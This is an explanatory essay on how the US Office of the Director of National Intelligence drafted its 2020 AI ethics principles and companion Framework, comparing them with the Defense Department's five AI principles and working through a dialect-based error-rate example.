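# How the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote its 2020 AI ethics principles

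## Why the intelligence agencies wanted AI principles of their own

On 23 July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published a short code of ethics for their use of artificial intelligence (AI). The code, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* (the Principles), has six headings: Respect the Law and Act with Integrity, Transparent and Accountable, Objective and Equitable, Human-Centered Development and Use, Secure and Resilient, and Informed by Science and Technology. ODNI also published a longer companion that day, the AI Ethics Framework (the Framework), which contains questions for staff who build, buy or use AI. According to ODNI's press release, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), the Director had recently approved both.

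The Defense Department adopted five AI principles in February 2020, and nearly half of the intelligence agencies belong to that department. Most of the public explanation for why the agencies still wanted their own principles comes from a talk that Ben Huebner, an ODNI official, gave in March 2020.

### The agencies, the Director and the civil liberties office

The agencies are known together as the Intelligence Community (IC). In 2020 it had 17 members, eight of them inside the Defense Department and nine outside it, where a Pentagon policy did not apply. Those nine were two independent agencies (ODNI itself and the Central Intelligence Agency, or CIA) and seven parts of other departments and agencies. ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists 18 members, nine of them in the Defense Department, because it includes the Space Force, which joined on 8 January 2021, according to ODNI's chronology.

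Under the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence* section, the Director heads the IC and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence. ODNI is the Director's staff, and it is smaller than it used to be. In November 2026, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) cited an NBC News report that the current Director, Jay Clayton, was trying to reverse drastic cuts made under a predecessor.

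Huebner ran ODNI's Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency (CLPT). The head of CLPT is also the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, a post Congress created in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Under the U.S. Code, this officer reports directly to the Director. The officer's duties include ensuring that the agencies build civil liberties and privacy into their policies, reviewing complaints of abuse, and ensuring that technologies "sustain, and do not erode, privacy protections". The same person is ODNI's Chief Transparency Officer, who leads the work of making information public without harming national security, according to ODNI's *Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency*. Huebner had earlier been the CIA's privacy and civil liberties officer and a Justice Department lawyer on intelligence matters, according to *Ben Huebner*, a biography from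 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The statutory duty on technology is probably enough to explain why a civil liberties lawyer, rather than an engineer, made the public case for the Principles. It also gave the lawyer's office a standing reason to be interested in AI before anyone had proposed a code of ethics.

### The 2019 plan for adopting AI

ODNI had committed the agencies to AI more than a year earlier. It released its strategy, "Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines" (the AIM strategy), on 16 January 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). The strategy was a response to the volume of data. In its text, ODNI's *The AIM Initiative*, the agencies' leaders wrote that the flow of data "long ago exceeded our collective ability to understand it". They cited an estimate by the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,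 which analyses satellite and aerial pictures, that at the current pace of collection the work would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037.

ODNI set four investment objectives and ordered them by time. The immediate objective was to lay the groundwork with shared computing infrastructure, usable data, and better knowledge of the technology, including how adversaries use it. In the short term, the agencies were to adopt commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, built for a single task. In the medium term, ODNI planned to invest in AI assurance, roughly the work of establishing that a system is reliable and can withstand attack, and in AI that combines several kinds of data, such as intercepted audio with video. In the long term, it wanted basic research on "sense-making", so that people and machines could work from a shared understanding of a complex situation.

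The strategy describes several ways machine learning can fail. A classifier depends on its training data, and one trained on pictures taken from the ground may fail on pictures taken from above. Another problem is "concept drift", in which the world comes to differ from the examples a model learned from. Software that sorts malware by type, for instance, constantly faces new malware. Adversaries can also exploit these systems, since very small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and fooling one takes far less effort than building one. ODNI added that there was "very little theory" to predict when machine-learning systems fail, and called this unacceptable for national security systems.

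These are engineering warnings, and the table of contents has no chapter on ethics. The closest it comes is a paragraph headed "Policy and Authorities", in which ODNI promised to consult legal, civil liberties, privacy and policy staff when developing AI policies. ODNI also promised a legal effort to break down barriers to sharing information, so that the agencies would not "inadvertently slow the pace of technological progress". The Principles can be read as filling the gap this left, but this is an inference, because ODNI had promised to consult staff like CLPT's about AI policy, not to write a code of ethics.

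### Analytics that change

On 4 March 2020 Huebner said at an event held by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association, that ODNI would soon publish AI principles. Federal News Network and C4ISRNET, news outlets that cover the US government and its defence technology, published the fullest accounts of his remarks.

Huebner began by playing down the novelty of AI. "Bluntly, there's a bit of hype," Huebner said; the agencies had used automation for decades and had long had procedures for handling large data sets. An audience that accepted this would naturally ask why old controls could not govern new software. Generative AI has since made Huebner's position harder to defend. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, calls it "the first cognitive technology", in contrast to the tools that the agencies had adopted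 before.

Those controls generally assumed that software would stay the same after it was assessed, Huebner said. The agencies assessed each "analytic", their word for a program or model that processes data to help produce intelligence, for accuracy, privacy and effect on the mission. Huebner called the assumption "entirely untrue by design" for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer. The analytic changes, and "it is not a human there making those modifications", so an approval might later cover something rather different from what the agencies had examined. Huebner concluded that they had to manage AI's risks "a little bit differently", which in C4ISRNET's account meant periodic review and a catalogue of an analytic's successive versions.

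Taken literally, the argument is too broad. Many machine-learning models do not change in use. Engineers train the model, fix its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and deploy it, and it processes the millionth image the same way as the first. Some systems keep learning after deployment, but that is a design choice, not an inherent property of machine learning. C4ISRNET's description of the AI as "constantly adapting or learning from each new bit of data" is wrong for models with fixed parameters.

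Even a model with frozen parameters still loses accuracy as the world changes, so an old test result no longer describes its present performance. In the talk, Huebner described this as something that already happened to ordinary analytics: "certainly the world changes on us, and the underlying dataset does as well". ODNI had likewise described concept drift as a problem of "all computer tools". Drift is therefore a good reason to keep checking models, but it does little to show that AI needs rules of its own. The difference between AI and other software may be one of degree, since a reviewer can find a programmer's assumptions in the code, whereas a trained model's assumptions are implicit in thousands or millions of examples.

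The argument is stronger for new versions of a model. When a model's accuracy slips, engineers retrain it on fresh data and put the result into service. People decide to retrain the model and choose the data, but no person writes the new parameters, and no reviewer can read through them like edits to a conventional program. The only practical way to learn what has changed is to test again, including on tasks that the old version did well. The AIM strategy's glossary defines this danger, "catastrophic forgetting", as a model losing most or all of its performance on earlier tasks when it learns later ones. Huebner's catalogue of versions therefore makes sense even if every version is frozen.

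Reuse is the best example, and it requires no change to the model. Huebner was "less concerned" about custom-built AI that does one job than about a tool that works so well that "someone steals it to do something else" without asking what data went into it and whether it would be as accurate in the new job. Huebner also gave the example of an analytical tool with a higher error rate for a particular population. If an agency plans to use it where that population predominates, Huebner said, "we better know that".

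The AIM strategy made this kind of reuse more likely. One of its guiding principles is that machine-learning models belong to the whole IC, not to the agency that built them, and that agencies should share a model even when they cannot share its training data. The policy made sense because skilled staff and labelled data were scarce. But an agency that receives a model without that data lacks the information that Huebner wanted it to ask for. Although nobody at the March event is on record as making this connection, it is the strongest reason in the documents for rules common to all the agencies, since one agency may rely on a model that another tested.

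The argument therefore supports a rule that approval of an analytic should cover only a particular version and use, and should lapse when either changes. That is sound risk management, but whether it amounts to ethics depends on who bears the errors. Huebner's case moves from risk management to ethics with the example of the population for which the analytic has a higher error rate.

### "How do you know this?"

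Huebner's other reason was that the agencies have to be able to explain their findings to the people who receive them. If the President asks how they know something that rests on an AI analytic, Huebner said, "that's a question we have to be able to answer". Huebner split this requirement into explainability, which here means understanding how the analytic works, and interpretability, which means understanding a specific result. An analyst might know how a face-matching program works but not why it matched two particular photographs.

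The duty to answer already existed under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for all the agencies' analysis. *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* (2007), from the Federation of American Scientists, records the directive's first version, dated 21 June 2007. The version in force when Huebner spoke was ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the then Director, James Clapper, signed on 2 January 2015. Its standard of objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, use methods that "reveal and mitigate bias", and consider alternative views and contrary information. Analysts must also describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies, and express uncertainty in set terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of 55 to 80 percent.

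An analyst who passes on a model's output without being able to account for it is thus already violating the directive, or close to it. Huebner was therefore asking for nothing unusual. ODNI probably wrote separate principles because Directive 203 covers only analytic products and the people who write them. It does not tell a data scientist what to record while building a translation tool, or a purchasing officer what to ask a vendor, and by the time the analyst sees the output, it may be too late to get that information.

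The President's question does not as clearly require interpretability in Huebner's sense. Intelligence agencies have always relied on people, whose inner workings they cannot inspect either. Under Directive 203, an analyst deals with this by describing a source's access, track record, and possible motives and bias. An analyst could similarly report what a model learned from, how often it errs on similar material, and what other evidence supports its result. Huebner's own example of unequal error rates calls for this kind of information, and it would be a reasonable answer to "how do you know this?" The answer would still be incomplete, because an officer can question a human source about a particular claim and check the reasons given, whereas the President cannot learn from an error rate whether a particular result is wrong.

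The difficulty persisted after 2020. At a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame said that AI able to explain its decisions and reasoning did not yet exist in the public or private sector, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). Even so, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that month that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would help check analysts' drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Errors can have serious consequences. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began planning a response to a false report, produced partly with AI, that a Chinese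 ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran.

Huebner's better argument for a separate text was institutional. Huebner told reporters in July, in remarks carried by Federal News Network, that ODNI had to write for 17 agencies with different missions and legal authorities, while the Defense Department was writing "one document for one department". The other evidence does not quite show that the agencies needed principles different from the Pentagon's. Federal News Network also reported Huebner as saying that the IC could not copy another body's framework because it had found no counterpart to its own concerns. In the longer quotation that C4ISRNET printed, however, Huebner was saying that the Framework, the set of working questions for staff, had no counterpart. Huebner said of the Principles themselves that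 "none of them will be surprises" and that there was "a lot of consensus".

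## Who wrote the Principles and what form they chose

Neither the Principles nor the Framework carries an author's name. The evidence for how ODNI drafted them consists of a few dates, the credits in ODNI's publicity, and remarks by Huebner and by Dean Souleles, the official who founded ODNI's AIM innovation hub.

### From the first work to the Director's approval

In 2024 Souleles said that work on AIM began in 2017 and that ODNI developed the ethics documents at the same time. If Souleles meant that ODNI was already writing a code of ethics, this is hard to reconcile with the AIM strategy of January 2019, which contained no promise of one. More probably, officials discussed the ethics of AI while they planned its adoption, and wrote the texts later.

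Huebner described the idea behind the Framework at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 31 May 2019, when he was still the CIA's privacy and civil liberties officer. According to the transcript, Brookings' *A Conversation with the CIA's Privacy and Civil Liberties Officer* (2019), the CIA then had more than 100 AI initiatives, and Huebner's office was talking with its data scientists about bias. He wanted the result to be a framework of questions rather than "8, 10, 12 ethical principles that look fabulous on the wall". People starting a new project would have to think through the questions before an analytic was ready for use, and there would be more questions for their managers. The Framework that ODNI published fourteen months later fits that description.

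By 4 March 2020, Huebner had moved to ODNI and said that the agencies had been working on AI principles for "quite a bit of time". C4ISRNET reported that he gave no date for their adoption and that ODNI was still building the Framework. The finished Framework is dated June 2020. According to Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (2020), Director John Ratcliffe approved the Principles that month. He had taken office only in late May, so the staff had probably done most of the work under earlier Directors.

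Huebner was at the CIA until at least the end of May 2019, so if ODNI began the work in 2017 or early 2019, somebody else started it. He may have contributed from the CIA, but this is a guess.

### The people consulted

On the day of the release, Huebner told reporters that data scientists, attorneys, privacy and civil liberties officers and "other key stakeholders" from across the agencies had produced the Framework together, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. ODNI's press release gave nearly the same list, without the attorneys, and also credited the group only with the Framework. But ODNI's *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC*, an article on the agencies' public website, intel.gov, credits the group with the Principles too. Federal News Network likewise reported that data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers gave input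 on both documents.

The difference may be an accident of editing, since parts of the intel.gov article repeat the press release almost word for word. It would also make sense if a few people at ODNI wrote a page of general norms while a larger group worked on the questions. Questions about version control and drifting data needed a committee of data scientists, but six short paragraphs on which officials already largely agreed hardly did. The group's part in the Framework is well documented, but the only evidence for its part in the Principles is one sentence by ODNI and a reporter's summary, and "input" could mean no more than comments on a draft.

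In the Brookings talk, Huebner had given a reason for mixing professions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some kinds of surveillance, had rebuked the government in a footnote for inaccurate statements about programmes at the National Security Agency (NSA). Huebner recommended an article on the episode by Susan Hennessey and John DeLong, who blamed poor communication, not bad faith. Huebner said of the lawyers, compliance staff, mission staff and technical staff that "each of them had a piece of it and no one had the whole". This explanation is charitable, and DeLong had once run compliance at the NSA. Even if it is wrong, mixing professions makes sense, because a lawyer cannot describe a model correctly to a court without help from the people who built it. In the Framework, ODNI accordingly tells developers, mission staff, lawyers, privacy officers and the consumers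 of intelligence to work through the questions together.

### How much of the drafting CLPT did

Huebner previewed the Principles in March, presented them in July and spoke of "the framework that we developed". These facts alone show only that he was the project's spokesman, because "we" could mean CLPT, ODNI or all the agencies.

The wording of the texts is better evidence. In the principle on transparency, ODNI promises to act consistently with an earlier code, the Principles of Intelligence Transparency. Huebner led the effort to put that code into practice, according to his official ODNI biography, *Chief, Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency*. His favourite question from policymakers, "How do you know this?", appears word for word in the Framework. The Framework also contains the project questions he had described at Brookings, including some that only a manager could answer. CLPT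 very probably shaped the Framework, although Huebner could have been quoting colleagues' drafts in March.

The only person credited by name with developing the Framework is Michaela Mesquite, who played a leading role in it, according to DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy*. Mesquite was acting chief of ODNI's AIM group, a technology group, by the time of the article, but DefenseScoop did not report which office Mesquite had worked in during 2020. Mesquite said that for a later, binding AI policy, the AIM group supplied ideas and expertise while a separate policy team did the writing in its own "black box". ODNI may not have used that procedure for a guide like the Framework, but Mesquite's account is a reason not to assume that the officials who explain an ODNI text also wrote it.

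CLPT and the AIM staff most likely developed the Framework jointly, with help from the agencies. Who wrote the Principles is much less certain. No drafting group, earlier draft or dissent appears in ODNI's announcements or the press accounts of the release. Souleles referred to "our working groups" in a July remark printed by Breaking Defense, but those groups were preparing further standards and procedures for practitioners. The lack of recorded dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed, since intelligence agencies rarely make their internal arguments public.

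### Principles first, then questions, then examples

Huebner said the Principles took the form they did because they had to fit many agencies. He told reporters, in remarks carried by Federal News Network, that ODNI's approach was to start with principles, move to a framework with practical guidance, and then publish use cases showing how different agencies applied it to different parts of their work.

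The agencies differ greatly in what the law allows them to do. As Huebner explained at Brookings, the CIA has no law enforcement powers and may not conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States, except to test its own equipment. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), another member of the IC, investigates crimes inside the country. A detailed rule on using AI to transcribe domestic phone calls would matter a great deal to the FBI and very little to the CIA.

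ODNI dealt with this by keeping the Principles general. They fit on a page and supplement an older code, the Principles of Professional Ethics for the IC. ODNI presents them as "general norms" for applying existing authorities, which they "do not modify or supersede". An agency could therefore accept the Principles without asking whether they conflicted with its legal powers. The drawback is that, although the Principles commit the agencies to some effort, such as looking for bias, they withdraw no legal permission that an agency already had.

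ODNI could instead have written specific rules, which are easier for staff to follow and for overseers to enforce. Souleles said that it was "too early to define a long list of do's and don'ts" because the technology was changing so fast. That is a good reason not to set technical standards, such as a required test or a maximum error rate, but a weaker reason for having no prohibitions at all. For instance, a rule that no agency may put a person on a watchlist solely because of a model's output would not go out of date as models improved.

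Principles alone would have been simpler still, but Huebner said the agencies' data scientists wanted something more. C4ISRNET quoted him as saying that they shared his concern for the principles but asked, "What do you actually want us to do?" He had raised much the same question at Brookings when describing his work with the CIA's data scientists on bias, so the demand was probably older than ODNI's draft. Huebner himself wanted a framework of this kind by then, and the data scientists may have strengthened his plan as much as prompted it.

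It is less clear why ODNI published a list of principles at all, since Huebner disliked lists made to hang on a wall. No official seems to have publicly addressed the change. ODNI probably chose a list because a Director can approve a single page, outsiders can read it, and anyone can compare it with the Defense Department's list. The principles also give teams a basis for answering the questions, since a team can decide how much error to tolerate only if it knows what it is trying to protect.

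The Principles and the Framework are both short. Breaking Defense counted six pages for the Framework and noted that ODNI had issued nothing like the 80-page annex that supported the Pentagon's principles. Busy staff are more likely to read a six-page document than a long one. But ODNI left out its reasoning, so readers cannot tell why it included one question and omitted another, and it had to rely on the planned use cases for much of the explanation.

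### The ten areas of the Framework

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) covers a system from the decision to build or buy it to its retirement. Most areas have four to seven groups of questions. The table gives an example from each.

| Area | Example of what staff have to work out |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether a method without AI would reach the goal at lower risk |
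| Legal obligations and policy | Which laws, agreements or contracts govern the data and the model |
| Human judgment and accountability | At what points a person must take part, and who that person is |
| Undesired bias and objectivity | Whether the data represent the setting in which the tool will operate |
| Testing | What level of performance the purpose requires |
| Builds, versions and evolutions | Which version produced a given output, and from what data |
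| Documentation | Which uses the designers did and did not have in mind |
| Explainability and interpretability | How to answer "How do you know this?" |
| Periodic review | How often to check the tool, and how much drift to accept |
| Stewardship and accountability | Who maintains the tool, and who can stop its use |

The area on bias contains the most careful definition. Souleles told reporters that every algorithm and dataset has bias, and the problem helped shape both texts, according to Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020). ODNI therefore could not have kept a promise to remove all bias. Nor would it have wanted to, because the agencies deliberately choose data and design models to concentrate on foreign targets, screen out irrelevant material and limit the use of information about Americans. ODNI instead addresses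 only "undesired bias", which it defines as bias that could undermine the analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. The distinction is necessary, but the definition is loose. Intelligence work often harms its legitimate targets, so "harm individuals" cannot mean all harm, but ODNI does not specify which harms count, so each agency has to decide for itself.

ODNI also asks how adding an accountable person might introduce cognitive bias. The question is useful because people often assume that human review makes a system safer. An analyst who already suspects a person may accept a false match more readily than someone new to the case would, and the analyst's approval then makes the match look better supported than it is.

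Several questions concern tools that an agency buys, including what happens if the vendor treats its methods as proprietary and what is the least information staff need before approving the tool. The CIA faced this problem in practice. Huebner said at Brookings that the agency had no authority to collect data solely to improve its AI. A vendor's training data might contain private information of no intelligence value, which the CIA should not hold, but the CIA still had to know enough about the data to judge the tool's bias. Asking the vendor for a description of the data, instead of the data themselves, is a sensible solution, although the buyer then relies on the vendor to be honest and thorough.

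ODNI writes that the Framework "is not a checklist" and that some of its concepts may not apply in every case. FedScoop reported that Huebner called it a "consistent approach to reasoned judgment". It takes this form mainly because the uses of AI vary. ODNI says they range from basic business tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and that the degree of human involvement depends on the assessed risk. Few of the Framework's questions can be settled with a yes or no. For example, how much drift is acceptable depends on whether the tool sorts office mail or helps to identify a suspect.

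A few sentences in the Framework could be checklist items. Every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment, and by then it must also be clear who will maintain, monitor and decommission it. Elsewhere, the Framework only requires staff to think about questions, such as who would receive a complaint that a tool no longer meets the Framework, and whether that person could limit or stop its use. A team could truthfully answer that nobody had that authority, and nothing in the Framework would prevent the team from going ahead.

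### The dialect example

In July, Huebner illustrated the questions with the example of a voice-to-text tool. In remarks carried by Federal News Network, he said that a tool trained mostly on one region's dialect would be "a lot less accurate" on another dialect, and that its user would need to know that.

Some invented figures show how an honest test can hide the problem. Suppose the tool gets 5 percent of words wrong in dialect A and 25 percent wrong in dialect B. The developers test it on recordings in which 90 percent of the words are in dialect A:

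0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

An agency then uses the tool in a region where 80 percent of people speak dialect B. If everyone there talks about equally much on the recordings, the error rate is:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

The errors have tripled, although nobody has changed the model and the developers measured the 7 percent correctly. The error rate is 5 percent plus 20 percent times dialect B's share of the speech. An agency that could tolerate a 10 percent error rate could use the tool only where dialect B made up at most a quarter of the speech.

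The Framework's questions on bias are the most likely to catch this. ODNI asks whether the data are "representative of the intended domain" and how relevant the training and evaluation data are to the operational data. To answer, a team has to compare the dialects in its test recordings with those in the region, and it will find that dialect B accounts for 10 percent in the recordings and 80 percent in the region. The documentation questions help a second agency that borrows the tool, but only if the first agency wrote down which dialects it had in mind. The periodic review questions apply if an agency first uses the tool in a region where people speak dialect A and later shifts its interest elsewhere.

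Two other questions could falsely reassure a team. The first is what level of performance the agency requires. If it allows 10 percent error, the tool passes with 7 percent. The second is whether the test data are representative of the training data. If dialect A made up 90 percent of both, the test data are representative, but the tool will still fail in the region. A team that relied on these two questions alone would deploy it, which is a fair argument for ODNI's refusal to call the Framework a checklist. But a team using its judgment would also need the separate error rates for the two dialects, and the Framework has no question explicitly about error rates by group. The closest is whether anyone has evaluated the AI for "potential biased outcomes".

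Once the agency knows about the problem, it can retrain the tool on more recordings of dialect B. The CIA would have to buy these or use ones it had properly collected for intelligence purposes. Alternatively, the agency can keep the tool and restrict what analysts do with it. A transcript with a fifth of its words wrong may still help to identify recordings a linguist should review, but an analyst should not quote from it in a report to the President.

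## Fitting the text to the Defense Department's principles

The Defense Department left a much fuller record of its drafting than ODNI did. That record helps explain ODNI's Principles, because ODNI worked alongside the Department's AI staff and released its list five months after the Department announced its own.

### How the Department got its five principles

In July 2018 the Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, to propose ethical principles for AI. Google employees had called on their company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military programme for identifying objects in video, and Breaking Defense credited them with starting the process. The Board's account of its work starts with the Department's request, so it is hard to judge how much the protest mattered.

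According to the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the Department formed an informal working group in August 2018 with people from about 25 organisations, including the armed services, the Department's lawyers and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Officials from partner countries also took part, and the group met 13 times. Meanwhile, the Board consulted outside experts three times, at Harvard in January 2019, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned to hold a public session each time, but had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes notice of such meetings.

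The Board sought out people with different levels of support for the Department, including people who did not support it at all. Its list of participants includes Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Board noted that the participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

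Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the project, wrote the text with members of the Defense Innovation Board's science and technology subcommittee. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" the draft to see whether it would work in practice. According to its main report, *AI Principles*, the Board also tested the principles in a table-top exercise and a classified "red team" session, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

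The Board approved five principles unanimously at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Secretary Mark Esper adopted them on 21 February 2020, according to a later Department of Defense memorandum (2021). The public learned of the adoption three days later from an announcement and news reports such as the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

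Esper changed the Board's wording before adopting it. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI, but the Department left out "outcomes." The Board also wrote that the Department should "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The Department promised only to "minimize" unintended bias, though it did not limit the promise to harmful cases.

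The Board's appendix on its process does not mention ODNI or any ODNI official. ODNI may still have taken part, because some experts asked the Board to withhold their names, and the Board's list of working group members ends with an unspecified "other Components". According to the Department's 2019 article, people from "the intelligence community" also took part in the Board's two practical exercises. They could have come from ODNI or from the Department's own intelligence agencies.

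### Two ways of drafting

The Department had outsiders draft its principles and asked for public comment before adopting them. ODNI had officials write its text and invited comment after the Director had approved it. ODNI's closed process may not have been much faster. The Board took 15 months from request to vote, and the Department took almost four more to adopt the result. Nobody has published a starting date for ODNI's work, but Huebner described a framework of questions at Brookings 14 months before it was released.

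The main advantage of the Department's method is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can see who advised the Board, read the public comments and find where the Department weakened the draft. Critics also had a chance to object before the text was final. Once a Director has signed a document, officials can accept the same objection only by admitting a mistake, or at least an omission.

ODNI's method also had advantages. The drafters knew the agencies' classified work and legal limits, and agencies are probably more willing to follow a text that their own staff helped to write. ODNI could also benefit from the Pentagon's consultation without repeating it, since a computer scientist's advice on testing a model applies to both organizations. The need for secrecy is a weaker justification for the closed process, because the Board held both public hearings and a classified session.

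The Board's consultation also could not fully replace one on intelligence. The Board devoted an appendix to the law of war but none to surveillance law. The advocacy groups it named include the Arms Control Association and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which work on weapons, but none that campaigns mainly on surveillance. A surveillance group would probably have focused more on agencies using AI to search Americans' communications than on missiles.

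### The missing supporting document

Breaking Defense noted that ODNI had nothing like the Board's 80-page document, then quoted Souleles as saying that staff needed to spend time working under the new guidelines and that the technology was "a fast-moving train". Federal News Network printed a longer version of the quote, in which he first said that it was too early for a long list of do's and don'ts.

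This does not answer the question about the missing document, though that may be because of how Breaking Defense arranged the quotation. The Board's document contains definitions, reasons for each principle, a survey of other organisations' AI principles, and chapters on the Department's existing ethics rules and testing procedures, rather than a list of do's and don'ts. The Board explained, for instance, that one principle may override another depending on the context. ODNI's page of Principles makes the promise of transparency subject to security but gives no other guidance on such conflicts. Because the technology is changing quickly, the principles are likely to be revised, and officials can revise a principle more easily if they know why their predecessors wrote it.

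The Board also attached twelve recommendations, including training staff and classifying AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk. ODNI's nearest equivalent was the Framework, which was more immediately useful to a team assessing a tool, while the Board's document was better for someone who wanted to dispute the principles.

### The two texts compared

The Defense Department's wording here is the adopted version, from its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The wording of the Principles comes from ODNI.

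| Subject | Defense Department, February 2020 | Intelligence Community, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | *Responsible*: personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI | *Human-Centered Development and Use*: "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where rights or civil liberties are at stake |
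| Bias | *Equitable*: "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | *Objective and Equitable*: "take affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias" |
| Traceability and transparency | *Traceable*: "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the AI, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | *Transparent and Accountable*: "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers", within limits, and accountability for AI "and its outcomes" |
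| Reliability and security | *Reliable*: "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing within those uses throughout the system's life | *Secure and Resilient*: best practices for "reliability, security, and accuracy", and protection against adversaries' influence |
| Switching off | *Governable*: "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways | None |
| Law | None | *Respect the Law and Act with Integrity*: AI use "will fully comply with applicable legal authorities" |
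| Science | None | *Informed by Science and Technology*: work with outside researchers and adopt advances and best practices |

Federal News Network somewhat overstated the difference between the two sets of principles on human judgment. It reported that the IC does not use the Department's "human in the loop" terminology, but the Department's five principles do not contain that phrase either. Huebner had said in March that a human-centred approach would not always need a person in the loop, and that the agencies had to work out "where's the human best positioned". The Department's phrase "appropriate levels" leaves the same question open. ODNI adds that human judgment matters most when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties.

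Souleles used satellite pictures to illustrate the division of labour between software and analysts. Software could reliably count the aircraft on a runway, he said, but it could not determine why there were fewer than the day before or what the country's leaders intended. He attributed this to the limits of the technology in 2020. The division of labour has since changed, as the CIA's use of AI to generate an intelligence report shows, so ODNI was probably wise not to write it into the Principles.

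The Department's traceability and ODNI's transparency serve different people. The Department wants its own staff to understand a system and be able to audit it. ODNI promises openness to the public and to its "customers", the policymakers who receive intelligence. A secret model with perfect records would be traceable even if the public had never heard of it. An agency could also publish a clear description of a model and still be unable to find out which data caused an error. ODNI left most of what the Department calls traceability to the Framework, which includes questions about versions and documentation.

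The Department's principle on reliability addresses Huebner's worry about reused tools more directly than anything in ODNI's list does. If a tool must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its tests count only for those uses, then a new use requires a new test. ODNI promises in its principles to maximise accuracy, but only the Framework ties accuracy to a particular use.

The lack of a "governable" principle is harder to explain. It is probably partly because the Department had weapons in mind, which can do irreversible damage in seconds, while an intelligence analytic usually produces something for a person to read. But intelligence and military AI overlap. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a member of the IC, manages the development of AI for Maven, now a widely used military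 computer-vision programme. An analytic that wrongly flags people for investigation can also do harm for as long as it runs. The Framework includes a question about who could stop a tool's use, but this is weaker than a commitment to build tools that can be stopped.

The Department's list has no principle on obeying the law. Board members explained in 2019 that they meant to cover only questions that the Department's existing ethics rules, including the Constitution and the law of war, might not. ODNI put the law first in its list, although its agencies were also already bound by it. The promise adds little legally, but it makes sense for agencies whose critics mainly fear unlawful surveillance. ODNI's principle on science probably draws in part on its AIM strategy, which relied heavily on commercial AI and outside research. Defense One reported that the whole list followed that strategy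 and had much in common with the Department's.

### Did ODNI follow the Department?

Federal News Network wrote in July 2020 that ODNI's documents "draw inspiration" from the Department's principles, but the phrase is the reporter's, and no official is on record as agreeing with it. Huebner said at the March event that his side had been "very integrated" with the work of JAIC and others, Federal News Network reported. But he also described the IC's own work as long-standing, according to C4ISRNET's *The intelligence community is developing its own AI ethics* (2020).

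Huebner previewed the Principles only nine days after the Department announced its own, so ODNI is very unlikely to have started from nothing after the announcement. But the Board's draft had been public since the end of October, which gave ODNI four months to study it before the preview and about four more before the Director approved the Principles in June. ODNI therefore had time to borrow a good deal. The dates also allow for influence in the other direction, through JAIC or the Board's exercises, although nobody has documented any.

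Shared themes do not settle the matter either, because two drafters who had read the same lists of AI principles would both include bias, accountability and reliability, even if they had never met. Many organisations had published such lists by 2019, and the Board surveyed them before it wrote its own.

Specific wording is better evidence, and the closest match is in the principle on bias. Both texts use "equitable", and the Department's "take deliberate steps" is very close to ODNI's "take affirmative steps". But ODNI's "identify and mitigate bias" probably comes from Directive 203, which has "reveal and mitigate bias". ODNI also introduced the promise as part of the agencies' commitment to objective intelligence, which is the directive's language. The word "outcomes" appears in the Board's draft and ODNI's text but not in the version Esper adopted, though it is too common to prove that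 ODNI worked from the draft.

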